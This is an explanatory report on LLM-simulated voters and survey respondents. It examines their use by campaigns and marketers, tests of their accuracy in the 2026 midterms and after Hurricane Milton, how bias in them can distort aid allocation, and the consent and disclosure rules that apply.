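With so few people, the researcher cannot estimate the best λ precisely either. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that small human samples benefit only from highly accurate predictions. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the predictions are worth using only when their correlation with the answers exceeds about 0.03 for 1,000 interviewees, or about 0.14 for 50. A model with a correlation of 0.08 would slightly improve the estimate for the whole population and slightly worsen the one for the minority.

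## Polling, policy and the people being simulated

Campaigns and companies already pay for simulations of public opinion, but they seldom reveal which decisions depend on them. As a result, people affected by a wrong simulation may not know that decision-makers consulted a model instead of them.

### Who uses simulated publics

The clearest evidence of actual use comes from politics. The start-up Aaru builds pools of simulated voters that a campaign can question about a candidate or President Trump's handling of an issue. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) lists Aaru among the tools Republicans are using. The Express Tribune had earlier reported that one campaign in California relied primarily on Aaru for polling.

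Campaigns rarely explain what they did with the results. According to *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security, the public learned only after the campaign how heavily Trump's 2016 run had relied on digital advertising and Cambridge Analytica's data. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may also stay hidden until 2027 or later.

Outsiders have not yet tested the accuracy that Aaru claims. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the company simulated every voter in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. One success is weak evidence of accuracy without a full list of the company's predictions, recorded in advance. NAXION's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* notes that vendors seldom offer their products for independent assessment, so most researchers test simulated respondents they have built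 themselves. The commercial products could be better or worse than these.

Marketers use simulated people alongside real ones. EMARKETER's *For marketers, synthetic audiences are the new focus groups* describes a study of today's children that quoted Jordan, a 13-year-old credited as an AI child, on how people are "getting lazy about friendships".

Ipsos, a polling company, tested AI personas during a British general election. After reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Real voters are unlikely to switch parties this readily, so the personas were probably overreacting to the text in the prompt. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* warns that AI personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and recommends them mainly for early creative work.

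Public evidence of language-model agents being used in government and international policy is mostly of research. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which presents these agents as believable stand-ins for people in simulated environments. That description does not show that officials use simulated citizens to set policy.

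### Two tests in the 2026 midterms

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, tested simulated voters on 14 competitive Senate races. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed population model adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party loyalties. GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* gives the first three rows below, based on preliminary results. The last row follows from the first two.

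| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Typical error without the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The polls did only slightly better. Both methods leaned the same way, and the number of winners they predicted correctly differed by only one. With 14 races, chance could explain part of the gap. The simulation got the direction of most differences between demographic groups right (a correlation of 0.79 with a large voter poll) but understated their size. It was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in 2022.

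A simulation by political scientists leaned the other way, toward the Democrats. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then reasoned in stages about whether each persona would vote and for whom. In the one week they simulated before the House elections, Democrats led by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits were less Democratic, so the extra detail moved the estimate toward the polling average but overshot it.

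The House simulation was compared with other polls, not with the election result. But even if the House polls had understated the Democratic lead by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation would still have been about six points too Democratic. No single adjustment would have corrected both simulations, and before the election it would have been hard to know which way to adjust either one.

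### Why a new policy question is harder

Elections are close to the best case for this method because models can draw on party loyalty, each state's past votes and years of published polls. Most other survey topics lack such data, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters. When a city proposes a new charge for driving downtown, for example, the model may have no earlier vote or settled party position to draw on.

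Elections add a difficulty, because the forecaster also has to predict who will vote. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, notes that people are bad at predicting their own turnout, especially in midterms. A simulation could therefore reproduce opinions well and still get an election wrong.

A more basic difference is that an election forecast will eventually be checked against the vote count. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes prediction from measurement. Forecasters can predict an election without interviewing voters, and some experts do so from economic growth and the president's approval rating. But no later event will show whether an estimate of today's public support for a policy was right. The only way to check it is to ask people, and simulation appeals most to those who don't plan to do that.

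### The residents a hurricane simulation misjudged

Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used a survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024. It covered their circumstances, daily schedules and storm preparations, including when they began preparing, how stressed they were and how much their lives were disrupted. The researchers set aside 189 respondents and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict their answers. They classed respondents as vulnerable if they had at least two of the following: a low income, a rented or mobile home, a minority background, or a health problem.

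In one test, the researchers deleted some answers, more often those of low-income and minority residents. Claude filled the gaps using each person's background and five complete examples from other respondents. These were its average errors on the hurricane questions, in steps on a five-point scale:

| Residents | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 39 | −0.41 |
| Others | 47 | +0.34 |
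| Everyone | 86 | 0.00 |

The overall average was exactly right, but the difference between the two groups was off by three-quarters of a step. If vulnerable residents actually rated the disruption to their lives at 3.5 and others rated it at 3.0, these errors would produce simulated ratings of 3.1 and 3.3. A planner would then conclude that the better-off residents needed more help. The published errors combine eight questions, so it is unclear whether this happened for disruption alone.

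The direction of the error also changed with the test. When the researchers deleted every hurricane answer from vulnerable residents, as if the storm had displaced them, Claude's guesses from background information alone were 0.61 steps too high. A planner therefore couldn't correct the error by always raising the estimates for vulnerable people.

Claude's average error fell to −0.12 when the prompt also described patterns in the other 757 respondents' answers and how vulnerable residents differed from the rest. In this test, Claude was slightly more accurate than the best conventional method for filling in missing answers, whose guesses were 0.63 steps too low on average. But the improvement required survey answers from other vulnerable residents. The comparison also includes only 72 vulnerable people and has no margins of error.

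### How the error reaches an allocation

Suppose a city has room for 900 households on its evacuation buses and divides the places between two districts according to simulated need:

| | Hillside | Riverside | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Really need a bus | 5% (450) | 45% (450) | 9% (900) |
| Need a bus in the simulation | 7% (630) | 27% (270) | 9% (900) |

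The city sends 180 too many places to Hillside and leaves 180 Riverside households with no way out. An official who checked the simulation against a citywide survey would find 9% in both and might approve the simulation. The citywide figures match because a two-point error in the large district offsets an 18-point error in the small one.

These numbers are invented, but the error is realistic. Ratto found that models tended to erase differences between groups in access to services, and this simulation similarly shrinks the gap between the districts. If nobody asks Riverside's residents, the city may not discover the mistake until the storm arrives.

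### Objections that better models would not remove

Some objections would remain even if simulated answers were accurate, including that a simulation speaks for people without their authority. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* argues that polls give the public a voice by letting leaders know what hardships people face and what they want from government. A simulated answer only predicts what someone might say, and "no voter actually gave it", as Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) puts it. If having a voice means being able to give one's own answer, even a perfect prediction does not give people a voice. The problem is worse when models describe groups as outsiders imagine them.

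Pollsters also draw conclusions about people they have never interviewed, and may use 1,000 respondents to represent millions. But random selection gives nearly everyone a chance to be included, and the estimate is based on answers people chose to give. The objection to simulation is stronger when someone publishes the results as the public's own view than when a campaign privately uses them to guess how people will react to a speech.

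Real respondents can also reject a question's assumptions or mention a problem that nobody had considered. Riverside's residents might say they would refuse to board a bus that doesn't take pets, which would make the number of seats the wrong thing to plan. A model might suggest this too, which could help a hurried planner, but the planner would not know whether residents felt this way or what else the model had missed. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli adds that models reproduce outliers poorly, although such people can change the minds of others.

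Digital twins raise a problem of consent. Someone who agrees to take a survey consents only to its questions and can skip any of them. A twin can answer any number of further questions, including ones the person would have refused. An inaccurate twin attributes views to the person that they do not hold, but making it more accurate increases the risk that it reveals political or private views they chose not to share.

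Aaru based its simulated New Yorkers on the kinds of data it collects, such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders. People presumably did not share such records so that a company could predict their votes. Novelli and colleagues call for explicit consent where the law requires it, collecting as little data as possible, and removing or disguising identities. They also acknowledge that more personal data may make a simulation more useful but adds to the privacy burden. A simulated population that matches only group statistics avoids much of this problem, because no agent represents a particular person.

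Simulated opinion may also change the public it is supposed to describe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that leaders may ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. People judge which opinions are normal partly from what leaders and the news report, and simulated publics usually contain too little disagreement. People with uncommon views may therefore believe they are more alone than they are and stop expressing them, which would make the simulation look more accurate later.

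Simulated opinion has already appeared in the news as if it were real. *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an Axios story on maternal health that reported that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The finding came from an Aaru simulation, which Axios made clear only in a later note. Fraud is a separate danger. Neal Rothschild, in *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), reports that a polling firm admitted faking results in two prominent races and then called it a "short-term social experiment".

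Stromer-Galley accepts that focus groups of real people never captured public opinion perfectly either. But different pollsters tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in an average. The polling aggregator 50+1 excludes simulated polls partly because their errors do not cancel out like this. If ten companies use the same model, their results may agree closely but all be wrong in the same way.

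### What simulation could save

The main argument for simulated polling is cost. A small charity or local party may be choosing between a simulation and no research. But online panels of real people are already fairly cheap for ordinary questions. Simulation would save the most money on groups that are expensive to reach, and Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues expect simulated answers to be least accurate for those groups.

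Simulation could also spare people distressing questions, such as those about losing a home in a hurricane. This is a good reason to test the wording on a model first, but a weaker reason not to ask survivors at all, because they may want to be heard and can decline to answer. Leaving them out also removes their influence over how the authorities distribute aid.

Piloting a questionnaire is the easiest use to defend, because the simulated answers never enter the results and mistakes in them do little harm. A simulated respondent can complete the questionnaire hundreds of times and expose a question that leads nowhere or a combination of answers that nobody planned for. Wang, Guo and McCarty's best predictions were off by about one step on a five-point scale, which is accurate enough to draft tables but not to estimate how Floridians prepared.

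Many surveys underrepresent some groups. Hispanic residents made up 26% of Florida's adults but only 10.8% of the hurricane sample. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues consider it risky to fill such gaps with simulated respondents when there are few real answers to constrain them. A model could instead help researchers decide whom to recruit. But when Wang, Guo and McCarty asked one which groups a survey after a hurricane would miss most, its ranking hardly matched the real one in Florida (a correlation of 0.12). It placed Black residents first, although their share of the sample was within a percentage point of their share of the population.

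Defenders of simulation can also point out that some human surveys now contain fake people. Anyone can join an opt-in survey, and Dimock writes that bots and dishonest respondents particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. The problem is serious for cheap online surveys but less so for panels that select people at random. Pew invites people by post, gives each one a single account, sends them fewer than two surveys a month and pays an average of $11 per survey, so they have little to gain from cheating.

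### When a campaign may use simulated voters

*Fake Plastic Voters* proposes rules for political parties that want to replace focus groups with simulations. They depend on what the party wants to learn, how much damage a wrong answer could do and how closely the simulation is tied to real people:

| Purpose | What Novelli and colleagues require |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming inside the party | Invented personas are acceptable |
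| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas based on real data, preferably checked with people |
| Paid advertising and voter targeting | A simulation checked with people, then a test on real voters before use |
| Learning how voters form and justify their views | A focus group of real people, whatever the stakes |

The last rule is strict because simulated participants tend to agree too much, drift from their personas and suppress minority views. The party wants to observe the arguments and hesitations that occur in a real discussion.

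In an imagined campaign, a party has three messages for swing voters. In a simulation, message A does best, B comes second and C attracts little interest. Real focus groups then prefer B and doubt A for reasons that did not come up in the simulation. The party runs another simulation to look for attacks on B, revises the message and tests it on real voters again before paying for advertisements.

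This procedure is sensible, but its first step may be riskier than Novelli and colleagues assume. They treat the early simulation as low-risk because the party uses it only to narrow the options. But the party drops message C before any voter hears it. If that message would have appealed to a group that the model portrays badly, the later focus groups cannot reveal the mistake. Including one rejected message in the human tests would at least provide some check.

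*Fake Plastic Voters* also warns that factions within a party could rerun simulations until one supports them, and that staff who rarely listen to real voters may lose the skill of interpreting them. It rules out three uses: modelling another party's voters to design attacks on that party, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. Because a party can run simulations in private, outsiders would struggle to detect any of these uses.

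### What pollsters must disclose

AAPOR's members amended their ethics code in June 2026 to cover simulated respondents. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and states that researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Anyone who publishes such data must explain how they generated the answers, how many came from humans and how, if at all, people checked the AI's work. They must also tell readers clearly when a sample mixes real and simulated people.

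Under these rules, Axios's readers would have known from the start that no people were involved. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues go further and avoid the term "synthetic samples", preferring "synthetic responses", because no people are sampled.

Pew interviews only real people for its published surveys and uses simulations only to study the method. Smith reported that Pew's digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. Pew expects that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but it still holds that the point of polling is to ask people. Pollsters have a commercial or professional interest in defending human surveys, and start-ups have one in replacing them, so the published tests are better evidence than either side's assurances.

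Verian, another survey company, complains that researchers rarely document how their settings affect the results. AAPOR's new rules require a description of how the published answers were produced, but not the results from other prompts or models. A firm could try hundreds of settings, as Cummins did, but publish only the most convenient result. Readers would have no way to tell, even though this would break the code's ban on knowingly choosing misleading methods.
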